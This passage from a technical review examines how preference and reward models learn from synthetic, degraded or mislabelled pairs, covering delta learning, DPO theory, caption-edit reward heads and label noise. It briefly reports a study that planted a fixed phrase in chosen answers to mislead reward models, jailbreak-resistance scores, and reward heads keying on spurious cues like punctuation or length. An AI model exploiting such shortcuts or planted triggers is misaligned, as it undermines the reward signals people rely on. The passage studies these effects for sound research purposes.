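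The same judge did much worse when the two answers differed in many places. In 205 cases, a model had tried twice to repair a corrupted answer and fixed the error only once. The judge picked the fixed answer 55% of the time. An automatic audit is therefore more trustworthy for inserted errors than for answers written separately.

Harm can also grow slowly as damage increases. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) added typing errors to 96 prompts at each of three rates. Human reviewers found that both the meaning and the key information survived in 92% of prompts at a rate of 0.1, 79% at 0.4 and 71% at 0.7.

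These were prompts, not answers. If answers behaved the same way and only their content mattered, a developer who paired answers at 0.4 with unrelated ones at 0.7 would get ties in 62% of pairs, the right label in 23% and a reversed label in 15%. Pairing two versions of the same answer should reverse fewer labels.

A developer can also write the damaged versions from templates. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, ranked five grades of explanation for why one sentence follows from another. People wrote the top-grade explanations and templates produced the other four grades, in an order "fixed by design, not by human judgment".

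For a sentence about a man playing guitar on stage, the lowest-graded answer is a remark about penguin migration, which clearly belongs last. The top two answers both explain correctly that playing the guitar is a musical performance, so their order is much less certain. Several reward models still reproduced the whole ranking perfectly. Bailleux and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the data, but a model that had only learned to recognise the templates would get the same score.

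### Small edits that aren't so small

A minimal edit should isolate the difference that matters, but language models often change more than they need to. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) improved answers instead of degrading them as the methods above do. They had GPT-4 Turbo improve answers from Llama-3-8B, a weaker model, with as few changes as possible, and used the originals as the rejected answers.

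They then measured how many words the two versions shared:

overlap = words found in both answers / words found in either answer.

The overlap between the original answers and their "minimal" revisions averaged 43%. Two separate answers from Llama-3-8B to the same prompt had an overlap of 39%, so by this measure a revision was only slightly closer to the original than a fresh attempt. In one example, the label rewards the revision both for correcting a miscount of Paris restaurants in a table and for adding a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital.

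*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 43% as a comparison of intended and actual differences. This misreads the figure, which only counts shared words and can't show how many of the changes were unintended.

The method includes a useful check on whether a particular flaw matters for a particular question. To test the rule that an answer should cite primary sources, for example, the researchers collect 20 answers to a question from several models. One judge scores how well each answer follows the rule, and another scores its overall quality without being told the rule. The researchers keep the question only if answers that follow the rule score between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations higher on overall quality. A request for a poem would probably fail this test, because a poem is no worse without citations.

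Dropping the check lowered a model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.3 to 28.7 in a single training run. Wang and colleagues attribute a larger drop to it, from 35.0 to 28.7, but that drop includes the effect of first removing two other filters.

### Wrong reasoning that trains as well as right reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before giving a final answer. In several experiments, models learned about as much from corrupted traces as from correct ones, so corrupting a step in the trace may not reliably make an answer worse.

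Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on problems that a formal solver can check, some with correct traces and others with traces unrelated to the problem. The two groups solved about equally many problems, and the models trained on unrelated traces did better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar result for maths and programming, where a small model improved a lot after training on traces full of wrong arithmetic.

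The effect of training on incorrect traces varies by task. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), training on incorrect traces gave the most accurate answers on one question-answering dataset, training on correct traces did best on a second, and training without traces did best on a third.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training a model on a stronger model's reasoning traces with wrong final answers could improve its mathematical reasoning more than training it on correct solutions written by people. Its explanation is that the human solutions are less like the text the model being trained would write, which makes them harder to learn from.

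All these models were trained to imitate the traces, so the experiments don't show what preference training would do with the same data. They do show that whether a trace is worse depends on how quality is defined. A wrong step makes a trace worse for a student who reads it, but if quality means how often a model gets the final answer right after training on the trace, the damaged version may be just as good or better, as with the noisy answers that improved reinforcement learning.

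Future experiments should vary the trace and the final answer separately. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) sets up 360 corrupted versions of its training data, in which the trace, the answer or both are wrong. One edit drops a division by two from the last step.

A correct final answer is also weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get longer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. A developer who labels traces by their final answers would make many more mistakes on the longest problems.

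### Preferring a 3B model to a 1.5B model

Despite these problems, a very crude ranking can work well. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with an 8B model already trained to follow instructions. They had two smaller Qwen 2.5 models answer about 265,000 prompts, always marked the 3B model's answer as chosen, and trained the 8B model on the pairs with DPO.

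The comparison dataset was used to train Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time. Its answers came from much stronger models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000.

| Model | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, source of rejected answers | 45.8 |
| Qwen 3B, source of chosen answers | 57.5 |
| 8B model before preference training | 57.2 |
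| After training on the 3B–1.5B pairs | 63.4 |
| After training on the same answers with GPT-4o's labels | 62.9 |
| After training on the Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The trained model outscored the source of its chosen answers by about six points. It also gained more than models trained to copy answers from a 72B model.

GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs. If one answer in each pair is better, at least one of the two sets of labels must be wrong on nearly 10% of pairs, yet training on either set produced a good model. The model trained on the size-based labels did slightly better, but probably not because those labels were more accurate. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured longer answers, and one of the benchmarks corrects for length.

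Preference training can raise a score even when the labels carry little information. Wang and colleagues found that training on randomly ordered pairs raised one instruction-following score from 25.7 to 29.7, though it lowered a legal score from 41.3 to 33.4. A study like this therefore needs a control with the labels reversed. Geng and colleagues ran one with a different 8B model. Training the model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the expected directions.

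A simpler experiment gave a much clearer result. A 3B model normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. The chosen answers had three, and the rejected answers had two.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Copying answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Preferring three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Preferring two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Preferring one answer with three headings to another | 6.1 |

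The model learned how chosen answers differed from rejected ones, and its outputs moved much further in that direction than any answer in the pairs. This is how training on weak answers can improve a stronger model, but it can also greatly amplify a small unwanted difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extended the main result to reasoning problems. Training a model to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's improved it, but training it to copy the 7B solutions made it worse.

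### Why an average advantage can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove that reversed pairs can cancel out in a simplified setting. A student and two teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each of which is a list of random numbers. The student and teachers each multiply the numbers by their own set of weights, add up the results, and answer yes if the total is positive. One set of weights always gives the right answer. The chosen answer comes from the teacher who is more accurate on average.

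With a simple preference loss, one question changes the student's weights in proportion to

(y_c − y_r) × x,

where y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected answers, with yes as 1 and no as 0. If the teachers agree, nothing changes. If they disagree, one of them must be right, so the pair is labelled either correctly or backwards.

Suppose the better teacher is right 70% of the time, the other is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The label is correct on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of questions and reversed on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Both teachers are right or both are wrong on the remaining 54%, so about 39% of the pairs that affect the student are reversed. Correct pairs still outnumber reversed ones by 10 percentage points, the same as the gap in the teachers' accuracy.

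Averaged over all questions, the change in the student's weights points along

θ_c − θ_r,

where θ_c and θ_r are the two teachers' weights, scaled to the same length. The better teacher's weights point more nearly in the direction of θ*, so subtracting the other teacher's leaves a push towards θ*, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

The difference also contains the teachers' mistakes, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own. Training on average helps if

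(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × m.

The three α terms measure how closely the weights of the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student, in that order, line up with θ*, where 1 is perfect alignment. The last term, m, measures how closely the difference between the teachers' mistakes lines up with the student's mistakes. Random mistakes rarely line up when there are many dimensions. For a student who is right 80% of the time and teachers who are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once the number of dimensions, d, exceeds 2,000.

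The factor 1 − α₀² is about 0.35 for a student who is right 80% of the time and 0.02 for one who is right 95% of the time, so the same two teachers give a strong student much less useful signal.

The proof makes three assumptions that may not hold for real preference data. One is that answers are either right or wrong, which guarantees that when one source has the better average, most pairs with exactly one right answer are labeled correctly. With graded quality, the source with the better average can still lose most comparisons, as in the earlier example where low-noise runs often failed immediately.

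It also assumes that labelling mistakes are scattered at random. If the reversed pairs are mostly stories, correct labels on maths questions won't necessarily cancel them out, and the model may learn to prefer worse stories.

Finally, the simple loss applies the same kind of update to every pair on which the teachers disagree, regardless of how the student already ranks that pair. DPO, by contrast, makes its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Once a model has learned the true order, these include the pairs with reversed labels.

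### When the larger model's answer is no better

A larger model can be worse than a smaller one at a particular task. For example, Qwen 3B is easier to "jailbreak" (trick into answering a harmful request) than Qwen 1.5B. Geng and colleagues measured jailbreak resistance in the small models and in the 8B models trained on the small models' answers. The 8B model scored 90.1 before preference training.

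| Pairs | Source of chosen answers | Source of rejected answers | Trained 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3 data | – | – | 79.1 |

Resistance fell most with the pairs in which the chosen source was less resistant, as you would expect if the 8B model learned the reversed order. But it also fell with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was more resistant, and with the Tülu 3 data. All four datasets used the same collection of prompts, so the prompts probably explain part of the drop.

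A reversal on one skill doesn't always hurt the trained model. On DROP, a test of reading and reasoning, Qwen 1.5B scored 14.1, below Qwen 0.5B's 25.3. Training the 8B model to prefer the 1.5B model's answers still raised its DROP score slightly, from 61.2 to 61.8. Perhaps few of the training prompts tested the skill that DROP measures.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels that prefer the larger model's answer against known answers. Across seven pairs of models, the larger one was right more often, by 14 to 16 percentage points on search tasks and 6 to 8 points on reasoning. In most pairs of answers, though, both were wrong, so correctness didn't show which was better. Training a stronger model on answers from one family of search models, with the 7B model's answers preferred to the 3B model's, lowered its score by 1.3 points.

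Size labels can also fail when the larger model's answers are better on average. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Only two pairings made the 8B model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers came from the 32B or 14B model. The rejected answers were much better than the 8B model's own. During this training, the probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell, so the model may have been learning to avoid good answers.

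D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw an even larger failure when they trained Llama-3-8B on pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as chosen and Llama's own answers as rejected. Most of those labels were probably right, but DPO lowered Llama's benchmark score by an average of 6.9 points over the course of training, while training it to copy the same chosen answers raised the score by 0.5.

They blame the many irrelevant differences between the two models' answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B and 1.5B answers also differed greatly from each other, and training on them worked. When every pair comes from the same two models, any consistent habit of the model that supplies the chosen answers is still a risk. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines this problem in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

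### The chosen answer matters more than the rejected one

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained the same 8B model that Geng and colleagues used in their main experiment. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and formed training pairs from them, holding one side of each pair fixed while varying the other. The table shows the model's score after training on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. Its score before training was 12.7.

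| Quality of the answer that varies | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (chosen always the best) | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | – |
| Chosen (rejected always the worst) | – | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the score by 3 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 11. In a separate test, improving the chosen answers while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers similar added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers added about 1.

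Scores on grade-school maths stayed nearly flat as the chosen answers improved (79.3, 78.6, 79.5 and 80.4), although Pan and colleagues, whose figures these are, report that scores on every benchmark rose steadily.

Their theory gives the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. If chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources, the trained model gives answer y a probability proportional to

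π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β),

where π_ref is the model before training, π_w the source of chosen answers, π_l the source of rejected ones, and β the DPO setting that limits change. An answer that the chosen source almost never gives usually ends up with a low probability, however often the rejected source gives it. That is why making the rejected answers even worse often changes little.

They also argue that a model can't reasonably be expected to produce much better answers than the chosen ones. In their example, β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the model itself, so the formula reproduces the source of the chosen answers. Developers typically use a β of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the formula raises the ratio of an answer's frequency among chosen answers to its frequency among rejected ones to the tenth power, so a ratio of 1.5 multiplies the answer's weight by about 58. This allows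 the kind of overshoot seen with the bold headings, and it may be how the 8B model outscored the source of its chosen answers.

The two studies also disagree about how good the chosen answers need to be. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers helped little once they matched the 8B model's own level, and that widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers helped until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale. Different tests may explain some of the disagreement, since the other study's clearest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged results across 11 benchmarks.

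For inserted errors, both results support pairing the untouched answer with a badly damaged one. Preferring an answer with one error to an answer with two gives the model a flawed answer to imitate. The two answers also differ little in quality, so a single harmless edit can make them equally good or reverse their order.

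## A reward model trained on captions with one altered fact

Even if the untouched answer is better in every pair, a reward model may learn to recognise some other difference between the two answers. Li and colleagues built 22,000 caption pairs in ten seconds and ran into this problem several times in October 2026. Their reward model is simple enough that algebra can explain much of what went wrong.

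### A small head on a frozen model

The reward model is built on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that reads an image together with text. Li and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL, so training changed none of its weights, and gave it images with captions. They took the hidden states from one layer, averaged them over the caption's tokens to get a single list of numbers h, and trained only a "linear head", which is a list of weights w of the same length. The score is

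score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The smallest version has 2,048 weights to train.

The chosen captions come from a public collection of detailed image descriptions written by people. A script makes each rejected caption by editing the chosen caption in one of four ways.

- It replaces a colour, number, size or position word. In a caption about two brown horses, for example, the red fence next to them becomes blue.
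- It joins the start of the caption to the end of another image's caption.
- It shuffles the sentences and drops about 30% of them.
- It substitutes the whole caption of another image.

In the 15,000-pair version of the data, 65% of the edits are word replacements and 8% are whole captions taken from other images. The researchers preferred replacing words to having a model write a worse caption because a replacement leaves the caption's author, style and length unchanged.

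Training takes eight pairs at a time and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to all 64 combinations of a chosen and a rejected caption. Only eight of these compare a caption with its own edited copy. The other 56 compare a caption of one image with an edited caption of another. The model scores each caption alongside its own image.

Nobody labels the pairs, but Li and colleagues used a human-labelled benchmark to choose which layer to read. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last one.

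The method grew out of a text-only version. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut web pages in two and trained a reward model to prefer the true continuation to continuations of other passages. This raised accuracy on a reward-model benchmark by up to 7.7 points. When they cut only at the ends of sentences, the gain was 0.8 points. They think the gain was smaller because the batches then mixed unrelated pages, which made the wrong continuations too easy to reject.

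### Results against GPT-4o and curated pairs

The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the better answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | 32B head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.8% | 72.4% |
| MMRB2 | 59.7% | 59.9% |

The lead on VL-RewardBench is 3.6 standard errors, and the results on the other two benchmarks are ties. One of those two, Multimodal RewardBench, was used to choose the layer, so only VL-RewardBench and the third benchmark are independent tests.

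The head's lead over GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench comes entirely from questions about hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that the head got 81.0% of these right, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o. The head scored lower than GPT-4o on general questions (47.5% to 49.1%) and on reasoning (66.3% to 70.5%). You would expect this pattern from training on captions with false details.

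GPT-4o is also an old baseline. Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7B reward model, scores 73.0% on VL-RewardBench. On MMRB2, *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reports 77.0% for its own judge and 70% to 76% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Even the frozen 32B model scores 64.6% there when simply prompted to judge. The head's advantage is that it uses less compute, because it processes each answer once and generates no text.

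Li and colleagues also compared their edited captions with RLAIF-V, a public set of preference pairs labelled by AI. They kept a 2B model frozen and trained a reward head on 15,000 pairs from one source or the other. Training on the edited captions gave 68% to 71% on VL-RewardBench, and training on RLAIF-V gave 66%. On the five Multimodal RewardBench categories that they consider most informative, the edited captions gave 57% to 58% and RLAIF-V gave 54%. The captions were more than twice as long, though, so the head trained on them saw more text. Training the whole model on RLAIF-V raised its scores to 73.5% and 61.3%, so the edits have a clear advantage only when the model stays frozen.

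### Why the score is a log ratio

Their Proposition 1 describes what the loss rewards if scores can take any value. For a given image, p(y) is how often caption y appears as an original, and q(y) is how often it appears as an edit. The argument has four steps.

1. Take two captions, a and b, of different images. The training data can contain a as the original and b as the edit, with a frequency proportional to p(a)q(b), or the other way round, with a frequency proportional to p(b)q(a).
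2. The label therefore favours a in a share p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)) of these comparisons.
3. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals that share, which happens when β × (score(a) − score(b)) = log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)). Here β is a constant that sets the scale of the scores.
4. One formula satisfies this for every pair at once:

score(y) = (1/β) × log(p(y)/q(y)) + constant.

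Pukdee and colleagues derived the same log ratio for chosen and rejected outputs that come from independent sources. An edited caption depends on its original, but captions compared across different images are independent.

The formula gives a caption a high score if it looks unlike an edit for any reason, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose every original is accurate and every edit adds a real error, so every label is right. The reward model can use two features of a caption.

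- The caption seems to match the image. This is true of 80% of originals and 20% of edits.
- The caption ends with a full stop. The script often loses it, so 90% of originals have one and only 10% of edits do.

If the features are independent within each source and β is 1, their log ratios add. Seeming to match contributes log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and not seeming to match contributes −1.39. A full stop contributes log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and a missing one contributes −2.20.

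| | Full stop | No full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Seems to match the image | +3.58 | −0.81 |
| Seems not to match | +0.81 | −3.58 |

The model lowers a caption's score more for a missing full stop than for an apparent error. It still ranks an original above an edit 95% of the time, counting a tie as half. But if it were used on captions written by a language model, and half of the accurate ones and half of the inaccurate ones ended with a full stop, it would rank an accurate caption above an inaccurate one only 65% of the time, compared with 80% if it ignored full stops. If all the inaccurate captions ended with a full stop and none of the accurate ones did, it would rank the inaccurate caption higher every time.

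Editing lowers the quality of the captions, as it should, so the ranking isn't reversed, and a judge in a pilot study would confirm every label. The reward goes wrong only on outputs that the editing script didn't produce.

*RRM* (2024) deliberately created such a trace by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in a preference dataset. When the same phrase appeared at random in some candidate answers, an ordinary reward model trained on this data was misled more than one trained to resist such patterns.

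Traces also occur by accident. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined tests in which a model has to tell a true caption from an edited one. Scripts had written many of the false captions, such as "olives and grapes inside a plate". Models that scored the captions for plausibility or grammar, without the image as input, beat the best vision-language models on nine of the ten tasks. Changing "red fence" to "blue fence" in a caption could leave a similar trace, because blue fences are rarer. Training a second head without the images would show how much of the score comes from the text alone.

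### Where the proposition stops applying

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition leaves out the eight comparisons in 64 that pair a caption with its own edit. Their example has two possible captions. One is the original 80% of the time, and the edit always swaps them. The 56 comparisons the proposition covers would alone put the two captions' scores log 16 (2.77) apart, while all 64 together put them log 11 (2.40) apart.

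The proof also requires that any caption could appear as either an original or an edit. The real data do not meet this requirement, because a caption taken from another image would never be an original for this one. Its log ratio is therefore negative infinity, and no finite score is best.

The biggest gap is that a linear head can't produce arbitrary scores. With an ordinary penalty of strength λ on large weights, the best head instead satisfies

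w = (β/λ) × average of [σ(−β w · d) × d],

where d is the chosen caption's features minus the rejected caption's. The σ term is the probability the head still gives to the wrong order, so the weights are an average of the differences between captions, with the most weight on pairs the head finds hard. Different edits produce different averages and so, in general, different rewards. The optimiser they used, AdamW, doesn't solve exactly this problem either, so the formula is a guide to the trained heads and not a description of them.

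The head can learn unwanted features, such as a preference about length. Word replacements keep the length the same, so they give the head no training signal about it. But the comparisons across images involve captions of different lengths, and nothing in the loss cancels those differences. On a safety and bias category where length largely decides the result, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. The 2B head gave shorter answers higher scores (a correlation of −0.57 with length) and the 8B head gave them lower ones (+0.44), although both were trained on the same kinds of edits.

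### Heads that learned the wrong difference

Using only captions of other images as the rejected examples makes the problem worse. The log ratio then compares how common a caption is for a given image with how common it is overall, which measures whether the topic fits. If captions are accurate equally often for every image, accuracy cancels out of the ratio.

Editing one fact keeps the topic fixed, so accuracy can affect the score. Suppose that 80% of originals are accurate and that each edit makes an accurate caption inaccurate, or vice versa. A fifth of the labels then rank the inaccurate caption higher, but the best score is still higher for accurate captions, by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

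The experiments fit this account. A 2B model trained in full on captions of other images got 99% of such pairs right, but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut based on length and style.

Another head learned to score a person's caption above the model's own caption of the same image. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. The labels may well have been right, since the human captions were detailed descriptions. But the head had learned to distinguish human writing from model writing, which doesn't help on a benchmark where models wrote both answers and the more human-sounding one was usually worse.

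Sun and van der Schaar had warned in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) that a reward model comparing a language model's answers with those of a person or a stronger model may learn only to recognize the source of each answer. They suggest first training the language model to copy the better answers, then using its outputs from before that training as the rejected answers and its outputs from afterward as the chosen ones.

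Another option is to limit the reward model's inputs. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, gave theirs only eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. It scored a stronger model's answer above a weaker model's 83% of the time for adult readers and 91% for children. When it picked the best of 16 answers from the weaker model, its choice beat a random one in 54% of comparisons for adults and 63% for children, excluding ties. The 16 answers were often very similar, which may explain part of the drop.

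Two heads can also get similar scores on one benchmark despite having learned different things. Li and colleagues used CLIP, an older model that compares images with text, to rank their edits by how much each one lowered a caption's match with its image. They trained one 2B head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the informative categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 78.4% and 72.0% on the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench.

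That 6.4-point gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real, but its cause is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and in 43% of pairs the edit comes after that, so the second head may have learned from edits near the end of long captions rather than from subtler ones.

The worst mismatch came from using a caption head to judge pictures. An image generator made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and a program checked whether each picture had the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. A picture chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. The picture chosen by the 2B caption head passed 6.5 percentage points less often, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.6 points.

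Damaging the captions more heavily didn't help either. As the number of edited words rose from one to three to all that could be replaced (13.6 on average), accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose from 82% to 99.6%, but the score on Multimodal RewardBench hardly changed (67.3%, 67.3% and 68.1%). High accuracy on edited pairs may therefore show only that the edits are easy to spot.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

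It makes sense to train a reward model on a model's own outputs if it will be choosing among them. Li and colleagues had their models answer each prompt 16 times and checked the answers automatically. For questions with a known answer, they looked for an exact match. For captions, they used CHAIR, a measure from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) that compares the objects a caption mentions with those known to be in the image. They then paired good outputs with bad ones for the same prompt and trained the same kind of head on the resulting 3,462 pairs.

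The table shows how often the selected caption mentioned an object that wasn't there, averaged over two sets of prompts and two sizes of captioning model.

| Caption used | Share with an absent object |
|---|---|
| The model's single most likely caption | 37% |
| Random choice of 16 | 39% |
| Choice of the 8B caption head | 40% |
| Choice of the human-against-model head | 42% |
| Choice of the head trained on verified mistakes | 32% |
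| Best possible choice | 8% |

The new head cut hallucination by 5.1 points compared with the single most likely caption (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). It still gained 4.1 points on a set of prompts left out of its training. The caption head did no better than random choice, although it scored higher on VL-RewardBench.

In a further test, the researchers planted one error in a copy of a caption, and the caption heads preferred the original at least 93% of the time. But the difference in score was small compared with the differences among 16 separately written captions, so other features decided which of those the heads chose. When the researchers made edits that kept the caption true, the 2B head preferred the original 51% of the time, as a judge of accuracy should. The 8B head preferred it only 29% of the time, so something other than accuracy was raising the edited version's score.

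Training on verified mistakes lowered the 2B head's VL-RewardBench score from 67.9% to 61.5%, partly because 70% of the new pairs came from questions with a single right answer, which left fewer examples of other kinds. The benchmark also uses other models' answers, with errors that people chose, and Li and colleagues think these errors are closer to scripted edits than to the model's own mistakes.

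The abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results are mixed. Accuracy on MMRB2 reasoning questions rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%. After further training on 2,400 verified pairs, a 4B caption head improved from 68.0% to 69.0% on VL-RewardBench. A reward model may therefore be able to get better at selection and still score well on benchmarks.

The gain in captioning is also narrower than a general reduction in hallucination. CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measurement, and it covers only a fixed list of objects. The head could have learned to favour captions that mention fewer of those objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a different measure to show that the captions became more truthful without losing information.

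The approach also worked for generated pictures. An 8B head trained on 3,000 verified pairs of pictures chose a picture that passed the check 5.4 percentage points more often than random choice did, though the interval runs from 0.5 to 10.3.

It is less clear that better selection makes a better model. Li and colleagues used DPO to train the captioning model on pairs of its own outputs. The share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified pairs and to 41.2% with randomly ordered pairs, so the preference labels seem to have contributed little.

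Work on other tasks also suggests that artificial mistakes are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues inserted errors into worked multiplication problems and trained models to detect and fix them. One model detected 83% of the inserted errors but only 20% of those that a version of itself had made naturally. The script used to insert errors could reproduce 99% of the natural ones exactly, so the model had apparently learned to rely on more than the wrong digits to recognise inserted errors. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) likewise found that detectors trained on scripted errors in summaries did poorly on the errors of real summarisers.

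Real mistakes help only if the labels are reliable. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trained a model to judge actions in computer interfaces, using 50,000 correct and 50,000 incorrect actions. Artificial mistakes worked better than natural actions that a GPT model had labelled as wrong. Training on the natural actions made the model a worse judge than it had been before. This is probably because many of the actions labelled as wrong were acceptable.

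## What reversed pairs do to a learned reward

The caption heads learned the wrong thing even when their labels were right. Wrong labels cause a different kind of damage, and its severity depends on where the errors fall. Randomly scattered errors mostly make a reward model less confident, but errors concentrated in one part of the response curve can make it confidently wrong there.

### Random errors shrink the gap between scores

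Suppose the better output should win a comparison with probability p, and a random error then flips the label with probability ρ, whatever the pair. The recorded label favours the better output with probability

p′ = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ.

If one output scores 2 higher than another, the probability that it is preferred is p = 0.88. If a fifth of the labels are reversed (ρ = 0.2), the probability that it is labeled as preferred falls to p′ = 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.2 = 0.73. The score gap that fits this probability is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is half the original gap.

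| True score gap | ρ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The order survives, because the formula can also be written as

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½),

so p′ stays on the same side of one half as p whenever ρ is below one half. Small gaps shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. Large gaps run into a ceiling of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 1.39 when ρ is 0.2. A true gap of 6 is three times a true gap of 2, but after 20% random errors it looks only 1.4 times as large. The model still picks the right winner but understates how clear the clearest wins are, which can matter in reinforcement learning.

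When the errors are random, more data corrects the order. With 20% errors, the majority of five labels on the same kind of comparison is right 94% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right more than 99.9% of the time. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) estimates that a loss that corrects for the errors needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many pairs as it would with error-free labels, where ρ is the error rate. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

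D-REX learns its reward with T-REX, which also tolerates some random error in the rankings. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced T-REX, randomly swapped runs in a ranked list for the Hopper robot and found that the method tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order.

### Errors that all point the same way

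On a reversed pair, most labels are wrong in the same direction. If 80% are wrong, the formula with ρ = 0.8 turns a true gap of 2 into a gap of −1. A majority vote over 25 labels is then wrong more than 99.9% of the time, so extra data only increases the model's confidence in the backward order.

An overall error rate doesn't show whether wrong labels are spread randomly or concentrated in a reversal. Suppose four fifths of the pairs come from a falling stretch, where 5% of labels are wrong, and one fifth come from a reversal, where 80% are wrong. The overall rate is 20%, the same as in the random example, but a model trained on enough of these pairs gets the order backwards everywhere on the reversal.

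In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, using labels with three kinds of error. In one kind, every label was equally likely to be flipped. In the other two, errors were more common when the two answers were close in quality. At equal error rates, the kind of error made no significant difference. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points.

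None of the three kinds of error is a reversal, though, because each leaves the chance of a wrong label below one half for every pair. The result is good evidence that scattered errors do similar harm whether or not they are more common on close pairs, but it is little evidence about errors that make the wrong label more likely than the right one on some pairs.

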